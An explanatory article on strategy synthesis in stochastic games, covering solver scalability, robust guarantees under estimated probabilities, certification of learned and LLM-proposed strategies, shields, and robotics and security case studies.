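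Extra numbers called potentials make the strategy easy to read off. A potential measures the temporary gain or loss from being in a state, which the long-run average does not include. The gate's potential is 1 lower than the base's because a robot at the gate may have to take a one-time loss, so the robot should rest.

A solver used for synthesis should record strategies or potentials while it computes the values, as the algorithm of Lu and colleagues does by working with strategies throughout. With the November algorithms, recovering optimal strategies from the values takes polynomial time, but still about as much computation as solving the game again. The reverse is fast. Given one side's optimal strategy, the values can be computed in polynomial time, and given a strategy for each side, a user can check in polynomial time that both are optimal, without trusting the solver.

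### How states multiply

All these running times are in terms of the number of states, which can be enormous even for a modest system. One robot on a floor with 100 positions has 100 states. Two robots have 100² = 10,000 joint states, and ten have 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰. A computer listing a billion joint states per second would need about 3,200 years to list them all for ten robots. If every robot has five moves and all move at once, each state also has 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, joint actions.

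Other parts of the problem increase the number of states further. A turn-based model has to record whose turn it is, and an LTL requirement adds an automaton whose size may be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. With hidden information, the solver may have to track sets of states instead of single states. Even a polynomial-time algorithm is impractical when its input has 10²⁰ entries.

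The description of the model stays short, since ten robots take ten modules of a few lines each. But deciding who wins a reachability game given in this compact form is EXPTIME-complete, so any algorithm provably needs time exponential in the length of the description in the worst case. Every practical method relies on some regularity that the worst cases lack.

If the ten robots are interchangeable, for instance, only the number at each position matters. This reduces the 10²⁰ joint states to about 4 × 10¹³, which is still too many.

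### Decision diagrams

Symbolic methods describe sets of states without listing their members. Seven yes/no variables can encode which of 100 positions a robot occupies, so ten robots need 70 variables. A binary decision diagram tests these variables in a fixed order, with a branch for each value, until it reaches "in the set" or "not in the set". If two branches continue identically, the diagram stores the shared part once.

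The set of joint states in which robots 1 and 2 collide has 10¹⁸ members, but its diagram needs only 23 nodes. The diagram compares the first variable of robot 1 with the first variable of robot 2, then the second with the second, and so on, and doesn't test the variables of the other eight robots.

The number of nodes depends heavily on the order in which the diagram tests the variables. If it tests all of robot 1's variables before any of robot 2's, it has to record robot 1's whole position and needs 383 nodes. With 30 variables per robot, a good order needs 92 nodes and this one needs 3.2 billion. Programs look for a good order by trial and error, but some sets have none.

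The attractor computation works directly on diagrams. One operation combines the diagram of the current winning set with the diagram of the possible moves and returns the diagram of all states from which the robot can force its way into that set. Its running time depends on the size of the diagrams, so a set of 10¹⁸ states can take less time to process than an irregular set of a million.

The method's first success was in checking hardware. In 1990 Jerry Burch, Edmund Clarke and colleagues used it on a model with more than 10²⁰ states, as many as the ten robots have. The model described a regular processor pipeline and included no opponent.

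Probabilities are harder to compress than sets of states. A decision diagram for probabilities ends in numbers instead of "in" and "not in", and sharing only helps while many states have the same number. During value iteration, nearly every state can have a different estimate, which makes the diagram as large as the list it was meant to replace. Concurrent games also require solving a linear program at every state, which Parker observed is difficult to combine with diagrams.

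### What the tools can hold

The published size figures for games with chance are several years old, but they show the order of magnitude. The 2017 version of PRISM-games handled turn-based games of up to about six million states. The largest concurrent game in the 2020 tests of PRISM-games 3.0 had 3.3 million states, but its players had almost no choices.

Six million states are enough for three robots with 100 positions each, which have a million joint states, but not for four, which have a hundred million. Ten robots fit only if each has at most four positions. A machine with a hundred times the speed and memory could handle only one more robot with 100 positions. Ten such robots have 10²⁰ joint states, and even at the 2 microseconds per state and round that version 3.0 needed in its easiest large model, a single round would take more than six million years.

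Users therefore shrink the model before they solve it. For example, merging the 100 positions into ten zones leaves 10¹⁰ joint states for ten robots and 10,000 for four. The merged model no longer records where in a zone a robot is, so it may be unclear whether the robot can reach the next zone in one step. Letting the opponent decide keeps the guarantee sound, because a strategy that succeeds whatever the opponent decides also succeeds for the robot's true position. However, the merged game may have no winning strategy even though the original has one. The user then has to split some zones and repeat the computation.

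## Does the guarantee hold when the model is estimated or the strategy is learned?

Every guarantee so far applies to a model. Taking the stairs guarantees a probability of 0.7 because the model uses 0.7. If that number was estimated by watching the robot on real stairs, the true probability may be lower. A guarantee that accounts for this must hold for every probability that is plausible given the data.

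### Intervals and a hostile nature

An interval model replaces each uncertain probability with a range that should contain the true one. Robust synthesis looks for the strategy with the best guarantee over all probabilities in the ranges, as if another opponent, usually called nature, chose the most harmful ones. If taking the stairs succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8, nature chooses 0.6, and the robot's guarantee falls from 0.7 to 0.6.

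The uncertainty can also change which strategy is best. Suppose a lift is known to succeed with probability 0.65. A robot that trusts the estimate of 0.7 for the stairs takes them, while a robust strategy takes the lift.

When an action has more than two outcomes, finding nature's choice takes a short computation. Suppose an action leads to the goal with probability 0.6, to a state worth 0.5 with probability 0.2 and to a breakdown with probability 0.2, and each probability may be off by 0.1. Nature starts from the lowest probabilities, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, which leaves 0.3 to distribute. It adds 0.2, the most allowed, to the breakdown because that is the worst outcome, and the remaining 0.1 to the middle state. The action is then worth 0.5 + 0.2 · 0.5 = 0.6 instead of 0.7. Robust value iteration does this for every action in every round and otherwise works as before.

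*Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* extends this to agents who move at the same time. After each joint action, nature chooses the probabilities of the next states. Nature has the same goal as the opponents, so treating them as one side gives an ordinary concurrent game between two sides. In each round, the program solves nature's problem for every joint action and uses the results as the entries of the state's matrix game, so it never has to build this larger game. The paper proves that the value is the same whether nature chooses after the agents or fixes all the probabilities beforehand. Nature also gains nothing by changing its choice between visits to a state, so the guarantee still holds if the true probabilities change within their intervals.

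The method is part of an extended version of PRISM-games. In one test, two robots cross a grid, and the aim is to maximize the probability that the first reaches its goal by a deadline without a collision. The table shows this maximum probability when the transition probabilities are exact and when each may be off by up to 0.01 in either direction.

| Grid size | Deadline in steps | Exact model | Interval model |
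|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 12 | 12 | 0.52 | 0.42 |

An error of 0.01 in each transition probability lowers the guarantee by ten percentage points on the largest grid, because nature can use the error at every step. Solving the interval models took less than twice as long as solving the exact ones, even with more than two million states. The largest model of users sharing a radio channel took less time to solve with intervals than with exact probabilities, because value iteration needed fewer rounds.

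One can also solve the game with nature on the coalition's side. For the stairs this gives 0.8, so under the interval model the robot's chances are between 0.6 and 0.8. A wide gap between the two results is a reason to collect more data.

### From counts to confidence

If the robot climbs the stairs 100 times and arrives 70 times, the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to estimate a success rate, gives a 95% interval from about 0.60 to 0.79. The 95% means that if one repeated the whole experiment many times, at least 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true probability.

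A strategy's guarantee usually depends on many estimated probabilities, whose intervals must all be right at once. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) describes the usual method for a single agent facing chance. The method is to count how often the agent took each action in each state and where it led, then compute one interval per transition. Dividing δ equally among the transitions keeps the overall chance of an error below δ. Transitions for an untried action get the interval from 0 to 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every interval contains the true probability, and the robust value is then a lower bound on what the strategy achieves in the real system. The argument also applies to games as long as the opponents can choose actions but cannot change the probabilities attached to them.

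This caution widens the intervals. With 1,000 transitions and δ = 5%, each interval may fail with a probability of at most 0.005%, which makes it about twice as wide as a single 95% interval. Halving that width takes about four times as much data.

The resulting statement, "With 95% confidence, the robot can guarantee 0.6," contains two different probabilities. There is at most a 5% chance that the data were misleading, in which case the same error affects every trip. Otherwise, each trip succeeds with probability at least 0.6.

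Separate intervals can also give nature more freedom than it has. Suppose a drone flies out and back in a steady wind that helps in one direction and hinders in the other, so the two legs succeed with probabilities p and 1 − p, where p is between 0.4 and 0.6. The round trip succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which is at least 0.24. With separate intervals, nature can choose 0.4 for both legs, which lowers the guarantee to 0.16.

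Schnitzer and colleagues reduce this loss by tracking what the probabilities have in common. In their example, a Mars rover communicates over two satellite channels with unknown reliabilities θ₁ and θ₂. Its chance of success at each position is v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂, where v₁ and v₂ are known for each position. An interval from l to u for one position means that l ≤ v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂ ≤ u, which also narrows the range at every other position. Finding the best strategy for probabilities linked in this way is NP-hard in general. The method therefore uses larger sets of probabilities that are easier to handle, which keeps the guarantee sound but can lower it.

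Collecting data until the answer looks precise enough can invalidate the confidence statement. Many programs sample the system, compute intervals, solve the resulting model, and repeat until the upper and lower bounds on the value are close. Each interval is valid for a number of samples fixed in advance, but here the data determine when sampling stops. If a 95% interval is recomputed at ten evenly spaced points during sampling, the probability that at least one interval misses the true value is about 19%, and with unlimited checks a miss is certain.

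Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, found this mistake in most of the published methods that work this way. Their tool instead uses confidence sequences, intervals that are all valid together however many samples arrive, so the program may stop at any time. It needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best, partly because it also uses sharper statistics.

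### Missing transitions and missing moves

Intervals on the transition probabilities do not preserve a guarantee if the model is wrong about which transitions are possible. Suppose a robot pushes a stiff door until it opens. If each push opens the door with probability at least 0.001, the door eventually opens with probability 1, but if that probability might be 0, the robot cannot guarantee that the door will ever open. A thousand failed pushes are consistent with both cases.

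Kueffner and colleagues point out that, for this reason, no amount of data can support a guarantee about unlimited time without further knowledge. It is enough to know either which transitions are possible or a minimum probability for every possible transition. If the minimum is 0.01, for example, a possible transition appears at least once in 459 samples with 99% probability. The first sampling algorithm with confidence guarantees for stochastic games, presented in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019), also needs one of these two pieces of information.

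The robust method for concurrent games assumes that the user knows which transitions are possible, so each transition's probability must either be exactly 0 or have an interval with a lower bound above 0. Robust value iteration can handle intervals that include 0 when the objective is to reach a goal. For richer temporal objectives, such intervals would let nature remove edges from the game graph, which makes synthesis harder.

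A missing action can do more damage than a wrong probability. If the opponent can lock the stairs but the model omits this action, a robot that always takes the stairs may never arrive, even though every probability in the model is correct. Trial runs in which nobody locked the stairs would not reveal the problem. A cautious modeller can include moves that the opponent may not have. The guarantee then stays sound but may be lower than necessary.

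### Learning a strategy and certifying it

A learning program typically plays many games and adjusts its strategy to the results. Suppose the robot trains against an opponent who always opens the door. The corridor then succeeds 90% of the time and the stairs 70%, so the program learns to take the corridor. That strategy guarantees nothing against an opponent who sends the robot back.

Certifying a strategy means computing the opponents' best reply to it, which exposes this flaw. The check does not depend on where the strategy came from, so a user can search for strategies with an unreliable method and keep only those that pass. *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (2026) does this with language models and a symbolic verifier, and *Natural Synthesis* takes a similar approach.

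### Short rules proposed by a language model

Aruta, Malvone and colleagues (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics*, use this approach to find strategies that are short enough for people to read. A natural strategy is an ordered list of rules, each with a condition and an action, and the agent follows the first rule whose condition holds. For example:

1. If the battery is low, go to the charger.
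2. If the door is open and there is nobody ahead, go forward.
3. Otherwise, wait.

The last rule always applies, so the agent always has an action. The complexity of a strategy is the size of its conditions. The conditions above can be written as "low", "open ∧ ¬person" and "true", which contain six symbols in total, so the complexity is 6. NatATL, the logic for natural strategies, adds a limit on complexity to the coalition formula of ATL. *A Model Checker for Natural Strategic Ability* (2024) writes this as ⟨⟨C⟩⟩^≤k ψ, which means that the members of C have natural strategies with a total complexity of at most k that enforce ψ.

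Checking one short strategy is easy, but there are many to try. Aruta and colleagues bound the number of memoryless strategies by a constant times (p + b)^(k²) · a^k, for p propositions, b logical connectives and a actions. For two propositions, three connectives, three actions and k = 5, the formula gives about 7 × 10¹⁹. If k is fixed, model checking takes time polynomial in the size of the game, but the constant factor includes this number. *When Natural Strategies Meet Fuzziness and Resource-Bounded Actions (Extended Version)* (2025) shows that checking also stays polynomial when actions use up a limited resource, if the resource limit is also fixed. *Natural Strategic Ability in Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) covers systems with chance, and its method for randomised natural strategies needs exponential memory.

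Instead of trying all the strategies, Aruta and colleagues have a language model, Qwen3-32B, propose one. The procedure has four steps:

1. The language model receives the whole game, the coalition, the limit k and the objective, and writes a list of rules for each member.
2. A program rejects output that is malformed, refers to unknown actions or lacks a final default rule.
3. VITAMIN, a model checker, removes all the moves that the strategy rules out and checks the objective on every play that remains. It also checks that the strategy respects the limit.
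4. If the check fails, the program can send the reason back to the language model for another attempt.

The program also checks the ordinary ATL formula, which puts no limit on the strategy's complexity. If the coalition has no strategy at all, it has no short one either, so there is no point in trying again.

Aruta and colleagues built a collection of 4,211 games with objectives to test the method. Five experts wrote the initial games, and programs produced variants by renaming actions, changing the limit or altering transitions. Of the 1,411 runs evaluated, 92% had the right outcome, either a certified strategy or no proposal when ATL showed that none existed. In 41 runs the language model proposed a strategy that failed the check, and in 72 it produced no usable strategy although ATL showed that one existed. Some of these 72 may have been correct refusals, because all existing strategies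 may be longer than k. The 92% excludes another 51 runs whose output was cut off at 8,192 tokens. Counting these as failures lowers the figure to about 89%.

The largest example had 50 states, a coalition of 11 agents and k = 100, and took about 200 seconds. NatSTV, an earlier tool that searches exhaustively, took about 312 seconds for 12 states, three agents and k = 10, and ran out of time at 14 states. However, an exhaustive search can also prove that no strategy exists. The games given to the language model are far smaller than those PRISM-games handles, which have millions of states, because a description of the whole game has to fit into the model's input.

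An accepted strategy is sound because the model checker alone proves it, as with the circuits that language models wrote. VITAMIN rejected the 41 false positives, so none of them reached the user as a certified strategy. A failed search doesn't prove that there is no winning strategy, because the language model may never have proposed one that wins. Only an exhaustive search or a negative answer from ATL proves that no natural strategy within the limit wins.

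### Certificates for strategies

The user of such a method still has to trust the model checker, which is a large program. A certificate is additional output that lets a much simpler program confirm the result. For single agents facing chance, *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (2025) provides a certificate checker proved correct in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. *Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games* (Baier, Cauquil and colleagues, 2026) develops certificates for turn-based games with opponents, chance and a parity condition.

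Their certificate stores a safe region of the game, a rank between 0 and 1 for every state, and a template, which is a set of rules about how often the coalition may or must take certain actions. The rank is an upper bound on the probability of leaving the safe region. In the running example, the safe region contains every state except "broken", and the ranks are 0.3 for s0 and c, 0 for the goal and 1 for "broken". A checker only has to confirm that the rank never rises on average in a single step:

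- Taking the stairs leads to an average rank of 0.7 · 0 + 0.3 · 1 = 0.3, the same as the rank of s0.
- If the opponent opens the door, the average rank is 0.1, and if it sends the robot back, the rank is 0.3. Neither is higher than the rank of c.

The play starts at rank 0.3 and a breakdown has rank 1. If the average rank never rises, the probability of a breakdown is at most 0.3.

The ranks alone do not ensure that the robot reaches the goal. The corridor leads from rank 0.3 to rank 0.3, so a robot that loops forever also passes the check. A template can forbid an action, allow it only finitely often, or require the coalition to keep taking one of a group of actions as long as it keeps returning to the states where they are available. Here the template rules out the endless loop by requiring a robot that keeps returning to s0 to keep taking the stairs. The trip then ends with probability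 1, and since it ends in a breakdown with probability at most 0.3, the robot reaches the goal with probability at least 0.7.

A certificate covers many strategies. The robot may try the corridor a few times or toss a coin at every visit, and the guarantee is still 0.7. The certificate allows even more strategies if the required probability is lower than the best possible one. In an example from Baier and colleagues, a robot must reach a factory with probability at least 0.75. It can take a safe path or a risky one on which it gets stuck half the time. The fork has rank 0.25, so a robot that takes the risky path with probability p satisfies the condition if 0.5 · p ≤ 0.25. It may take the risky path up to half the time, for instance when it is in a hurry.

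Baier and colleagues tested this freedom in a simulated hallway, where at each step a robot chose the allowed move that caused the least mechanical wear. This reduced wear by 40% compared with the original strategy and kept the same guaranteed probability of about 0.86. The simulated person moved at random, but the guarantee covers every way the person can move in the model.

For parity conditions, the initial strategies came from Mungojerrie, a reinforcement learning tool whose model checker and learner gave different results on some games. With the ranks, a user can confirm the probability of staying in the safe region without deciding which result was right. The user checks one inequality for each action of the opponent and, for a memoryless strategy, one for each state of the coalition. The template comes from another solver, PeSTel, and has no equally simple check, so the user has to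 trust PeSTel or verify the template separately. Computing the certificates took between a few seconds and about a minute for games with 257 to 34,645 states, not counting the time to find the initial strategy.

The same check can cover estimated probabilities by treating nature as another opponent. If the stairs succeed with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8, ranks of 0.4 for s0 and c satisfy the inequalities for every probability in that range, so the certificate proves the guarantee of 0.6. For concurrent games with discounted rewards, Asadi and Chatterjee define a different witness, consisting of a strategy for each side and interval bounds on the values. A program can check this witness in polynomial time and use it to compute the game's value to the required precision.

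## What has strategy synthesis achieved for robots and vehicles?

A robot arm and the blocks on the table in front of it can take infinitely many positions, but most of the methods so far need a game with finitely many states. Abstraction replaces the continuous system with such a game. The guarantee holds for the game, but it holds for the robot only if the game leaves out nothing that affects the guarantee.

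### From continuous motion to a finite game

*Stochastic Games for Interactive Manipulation Domains* (Muvvala, Wells and colleagues, 2024) builds such a game for a robot arm that moves blocks while a person works at the same table. The game has a few regions where blocks may go, one region for everywhere else, and one each for the robot's gripper and the person's hand. A state records each block's region and whose turn it is, but not the block's exact position within the region or the arm's joint angles.

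The actions are equally coarse. "Grasp the blue block" covers reaching for the block and closing the gripper, and in one example it succeeds with probability 0.9. The person can move any block to any region, or hold on to it for a while. The task is an LTLf formula about regions. For an arch with the blue block on top, it is

F(supports ∧ blue on top) ∧ G(¬supports → ¬blue on top),

where "supports" means that both supporting blocks are in place. The second half forbids putting the top on too early.

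In reality the person and the robot move at the same time. The game is turn-based because Muvvala and colleagues assume that nothing interrupts the gripper while it grasps or releases a block, and that the person's moves take priority over the rest of the robot's motion. If the person takes the blue block while the arm is still reaching for it, the game moves to the state where the person holds the block, and the robot takes the action the strategy gives for that state.

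A person who may act after every robot action can undo everything the robot does, so the robot cannot guarantee that it will finish. Earlier work capped the total number of interventions, for example at 30. The strategy then assumes that the person stops after the thirtieth, although someone who has interfered 30 times is likely to do it again. Muvvala and colleagues instead limit the ratio of human to robot actions, or assume a 5% chance at every state that the person stops interfering for good. After 60 such chances, the probability that the person is still interfering is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%.

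### What must hold on the physical robot

Each action has to work from every physical arrangement that the model treats as the same state. If a block at the far edge of a region is almost out of reach, grasping it may fail much more often than the model's 10%. Smaller regions can fix this but add states. Using the lowest success probability anywhere in the region also keeps the guarantee sound, but may lower the guaranteed value.

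The robot also has to recognise the state. If its camera puts a block in the wrong region, the strategy chooses an action for the wrong state. The guarantee assumes that the person keeps to the modelled moves and timing, so it does not cover someone who knocks a block away just as the gripper closes. The probabilities usually come from trials, so the model needs probability intervals to protect the guarantee against estimation errors.

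### Sharing a table with a person

*Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, a 2026 survey, notes that researchers have modelled people as adversaries, as collaborators and as agents with uncertain behaviour. A stochastic game can combine these models, and Muvvala and colleagues tested one such combination on a real robot arm that plays tic-tac-toe against a person. Each player chooses where to aim, but both have unsteady hands, so chance determines whether the marker lands in the intended cell or a free one nearby.

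The computed strategy depends on the objective. To maximise its own probability of winning, the robot starts in the middle and then prefers crowded parts of the board, where there are fewer free cells to slip into. To minimise the person's probability of winning, it also starts in the middle but then leaves free cells around the ones the person needs, so the person is more likely to miss. Both results depend on the assumed unsteadiness, and the computed probability may be too high against a steadier player.

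For many shared tasks, no strategy works against everyone. In *Maximal Adaptation, Minimal Guidance* (Gitelson, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm and a person take turns placing or removing blocks on a 3 × 3 board. The robot must repeatedly reach a position with at least four blocks and no two of them side by side. A person who keeps getting in the way can prevent this forever.

Their method therefore computes two templates, one for the person and one for the robot. Each is a set of rules like those in strategy certificates. If the person follows theirs, every robot strategy that follows the robot's template completes the task. The person's rules are no stricter than necessary, because every play in which the robot succeeds obeys them. The robot picks at random among the actions its template allows, so if it keeps returning to the same state, it eventually tries something else.

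If the person always builds a diagonal while the robot is trying to fill the middle cells of the four sides, the robot can switch to the corners, where its own pattern can include the diagonal. If no adjustment works, the robot asks for help. It tracks how often the person breaks the template, and once that frequency exceeds a threshold α, a display suggests a move, such as removing the block in the centre.

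Gitelson and colleagues ran this on a physical arm and, for a larger test, in Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen in which two cooks make soup. The robot's partner in the kitchen was a program that chose its moves with fixed probabilities. When both cooks had the same recipe, the robot never needed to ask for anything. When one recipe had three onions and the other had two, a threshold of α = 0.07 led to about half of the soups following each recipe.

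The guarantee holds only if the person eventually complies with the requests. This is weaker than a guarantee against all opponents, but a person who ignores every request could defeat any strategy on this task.

### Two early studies of vehicles

In 2013, Chen, Kwiatkowska and colleagues published the first application of stochastic games with several objectives. *Synthesis for Multi-Objective Stochastic Games* computes strategies for a car driving through English villages. They took the road maps from OpenStreetMap and modelled each stretch of road as a small game. First, at most two possible hazards are drawn at random, with hazards more likely on longer roads. The environment, acting as the opponent, picks one of them. The car then reacts, and each reaction has some probability of causing an accident.

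| Hazard | Possible reactions, with the probability of an accident |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian | brake 0.01, change lane 0.03, honk 0.04 |
| Traffic jam | honk 0.01, make a U-turn 0.02 |
| Obstacle | change lane 0.02, make a U-turn 0.02 |

If all goes well, the car chooses its next road. A reaction that breaks the rules, such as changing lanes on a single-lane road, ends the trip.

The car's three objectives are to reach its destination, avoid accidents and drive on good roads. The road-quality score is the sum of each road's quality times its length. The program approximated the three-dimensional Pareto curve for the village of Charlton-on-Otmoor. For this village and for Islip, it then built a strategy that reaches the destination and avoids accidents, each with probability at least 0.7, and has an expected quality score of at least 6, whichever hazards the environment picks.

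The first two requirements overlap because an accident ends the trip, so a car that reaches its destination road has had no accident on the way. The trade-off with road quality is sharper, because every extra stretch of good road raises the score but also brings new hazards. In Islip the strategy sometimes takes roads that do not lead towards the destination, which is allowed because the car only has to arrive 70% of the time.

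The accident probabilities were placeholder values for a prototype, and a 30% chance of an accident per trip would be unacceptable in a real car. The strategies were not tested on a vehicle, only by calculating how they behave when the hazards are random.

The second study, *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators* (Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues, 2015), concerns an unmanned aircraft that shares decisions with a human operator. The aircraft flies a surveillance mission over a road network with six waypoints and several restricted zones, where flying is dangerous. The autopilot chooses most of the route. The operator steers the camera and can make the aircraft circle again if the pictures are poor. The operator also chooses the angle at which the aircraft approaches or leaves a waypoint and, at three checkpoints, can choose the next road.

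The game treats the operator as the opponent, although the operator is not hostile. The autopilot's strategy therefore works without assuming which roads the operator prefers. But the model also allows the operator to send the aircraft round the same loop forever. Feng and colleagues therefore add a delegation probability, the chance that the operator leaves the choice of road at a checkpoint to the autopilot.

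For a mission that covers three waypoints, the guaranteed expected time is about 3,500 units if the operator never delegates. It falls below about 500 once the operator delegates at least 40% of the choices. In a version without an opponent, where the operator picks roads with known probabilities, the same mission takes about 400 units with an average of 0.75 visits to restricted zones, or at least 1,040 units with no visits. Much of the gap between 400 and 3,500 comes from making no assumptions about the operator's choices.

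The figures for the operator's fatigue and accuracy are invented, though they follow trends from research on human performance, and no aircraft flew. Elfar, Zhu and colleagues (2019) instead ran experiments with people to find out how operators check an aircraft's reported location. In their game, an attacker falsifies that location and a human operator checks it.

*Controller Synthesis Method for Multi-Agent System Based on Temporal Logic Specification* (Huang and Cao, 2025) covers agents that partly cooperate and partly compete, but assumes that the other agents act with fixed probabilities. In its only example, three philosophers share forks, and the controller ensures with probability 1 that two of them keep getting to eat. The third follows fixed probabilities, so the result doesn't cover a rival who behaves differently.

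### Shields for learned controllers

In the studies above, the synthesised strategy makes all the robot's decisions. A shield leaves most of them to a learned controller and steps in only when an action would be unsafe. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits the idea to Alshiekh and colleagues (2018). A shield based on a safety game works as follows:

1. An engineer builds a game that contains only what matters for safety, and marks the hazardous states.
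2. An algorithm computes the safe set, from which the robot can avoid the hazards forever whatever the opponent does.
3. For each safe state, the algorithm lists the actions that are certain to keep the robot in the safe set. This table is the shield.
4. At each step the learned controller proposes an action. If the action is in the table, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the robot takes one of the listed actions, for example the one that the controller rates highest.
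5. The learning algorithm updates the controller using the action that the robot actually took.

Suppose a robot moves along a row of cells, and cell 0 is the edge of a drop. At each step the robot moves one cell left or right, or stays put, and then a person may push it one cell towards the edge.

| Robot's cell | Actions the shield allows |
|---|---|
| 1 | right |
| 2 | stay, right |
| 3 or higher | left, stay, right |

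From cell 2, a step left would put the robot in cell 1, where one push would send it over the edge. A controller that has learned to move toward the edge may keep proposing that step, and the shield will block it every time. The shield never interferes from cell 3 onwards.

A shield filters a controller's actions without changing how the controller learns, so it works with any learning algorithm (*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, 2026). It also protects the robot during training, when an untrained controller would otherwise try dangerous actions.

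If some risk is unavoidable, the shield can allow every action whose risk is below a threshold. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this in a simulated grid where a robot may slip into lava. Shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 kept the robot away from the lava with only a few accidents. Without a shield, the controller learned the task reasonably well, but the robot slipped into the lava throughout training. In a second test, the controller had a shield computed against a worst-case adversary with a threshold of 0, so it didn't have to learn avoidance by trial and error.

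Because the threshold applies to each action separately, the risk can still build up over many steps, as with the shield for imperfect perception.

The safety guarantee depends on the model in step 1, which may be unknown. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the model from data and updates the shield during training. But the robot may have to try actions outside the shield to find out whether they are safe. The data-driven method for linear models proposes a larger safe set from one dataset, tries to certify it with another, and enlarges the shield only if the certification succeeds.

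Some shields avoid the grid and let a learned action through only if a simple backup controller could still return the robot to a verified safe region. How useful they are depends on the backup controller. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), a simulated one-legged hopping robot stayed perfectly safe and collected the full reward for staying upright, but only because the shield overrode the learned controller at every step.

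A shield also cannot make the robot finish its task. In an example from Gitelson and colleagues, a person and a robot each insist on a different diagonal, so neither diagonal is ever completed, even though both act safely.

### Are the models too coarse and too small?

The main objection to this work is that its games are far simpler than the real problem, with a few cells or roads and a short list of moves. The table gives the largest game in each study and the time needed to solve it. Kwiatkowska and colleagues measured the times in the first three rows in 2017.

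| Study | Largest game | Solving time | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, driving | 1,527 states | 33 minutes | calculation only |
| Feng and colleagues, unmanned aircraft | 6,251 states | 11 to 15 minutes | calculation only |
| Electrical network of an aircraft | two games of 24,744 states | 55 and 40 minutes | calculation only |
| Gitelson and colleagues, blocks | about 7,000 states | 6 seconds | physical arm |
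| Gitelson and colleagues, kitchen | about 68,000 states | 3 minutes | simulation |
| Muvvala and colleagues, five blocks and nine locations | 2.3 million states | 11 minutes | calculation only |

The first three games are small because each has several objectives, which makes a game much slower to solve. The driving game for Charlton-on-Otmoor has only 501 states but took 43 minutes, even longer than the one for Islip. The largest game has a single objective, and it could not be extended to a tenth location because the program that builds the model ran out of memory.

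The coarseness of the models is a much stronger objection to the driving study than to the tabletop studies. Whether a car hits a pedestrian depends on speeds and distances, and the driving model replaces all of these with a fixed probability of 1% to 4%. In the block tasks, the requirement is about which cell each block is in, so a model that records only the cells loses little if the arm can reliably place blocks in the intended cells.

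Two methods partly solve the problem of size. One is to split the system, as in the electrical network, where a single game for both halves could have up to 24,744², or about 600 million, states. The other is to use the game only to compute a shield, which can ignore everything that does not affect safety. Neither helps much when many robots share a small space, because each robot's position then affects the safety of the others. In the driving, flying and tabletop studies, the coalition has only one machine.

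The physical demonstrations also provide little evidence for the guarantees. They show that an arm can carry out a synthesised strategy, but they do not measure how often it succeeds. A more demanding test would compare the computed bound with the robot's success rate over several hundred runs in which people try to defeat it. A rate clearly below the bound would show that the game had left out something important.

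## What has strategy synthesis achieved in security?

Defenders of a network or a building have more reason to want a guarantee against every possible opponent than designers of a robot arm do, since a person sharing a table with the arm is rarely trying to defeat it. Defenders usually don't know who will attack or why. Because an attacker who learns how a system is protected can change plans, records of past attacks are a poor guide to the next one. If a warehouse guards the door that most burglars have used, the next burglar may try another way in. Defenders don't have to predict which attack will come if their strategy works against every attacker in the model.

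### Attack–defence trees

Security engineers often describe threats as attack trees, which Bruce Schneier introduced in 1999. An attack tree has the attacker's goal at the top and splits it into smaller goals until only basic steps remain. The attacker has to achieve one branch of an OR node and all branches of an AND node. An attack–defence tree adds steps for the defender that can cancel attack steps. The attacker may also have steps that cancel a defence, such as disabling a camera.

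In a small example tree, an intruder can try to enter a storeroom through a door, which succeeds with probability 0.5, or through a loading dock, which succeeds with probability 0.2. The defender can fit the door with a sensor that stops an intruder there with probability 0.8. The top node is an OR with two branches, "dock" and "door, unless the sensor works".

In the corresponding stochastic game, the defender first decides whether to fit the sensor. The intruder sees this decision and chooses which entrances to try, and chance then determines which steps work. The table shows the probability that the intruder gets in.

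| Intruder tries | No sensor | Sensor |
|---|---|---|
| door only | 0.5 | 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.1 |
| dock only | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| both | 1 − 0.5 · 0.8 = 0.6 | 1 − 0.9 · 0.8 = 0.28 |

A failed attempt has no penalty, so the intruder's best strategy is to try both. The defender compares intrusion probabilities of 0.6 and 0.28 and fits the sensor, which guarantees that the intruder stays out with probability at least 0.72. The guarantee also holds against an intruder who doesn't know about the sensor.

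For models without probabilities, *Attack–Defense Trees and Two-Player Binary Zero-Sum Extensive Form Games Are Equivalent* (2010) shows how to convert each tree into a game and each game into a tree while preserving who wins.

### A virus and a warehouse

In *Quantitative Verification and Synthesis of Attack-Defence Scenarios*, Aslanyan, Nielson and Parker (2016) automated the translation for trees with probabilities and solved the games with PRISM-games. Their trees can also require one subgoal to come before another, which divides an attack into phases. Each phase becomes a small game like the one for the storeroom, and both sides can react to the outcomes of earlier phases. The program turns the computed strategy back into a decision tree, with rules such as "if the first phase succeeded, run the anti-virus program".

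In an introductory example, an attacker has to deliver a virus to a computer, get past an anti-virus program and run the file, which the defender can counter by restoring the system registry. The best attack gets through the three phases with probabilities 0.68, 0.3 and 0.11, so it succeeds with probability 0.023. An attacker who delivers the virus only by e-mail, and not also on a USB stick, succeeds with probability 0.007. Simulating only the e-mail attack would therefore underestimate the risk by a factor of more than three.

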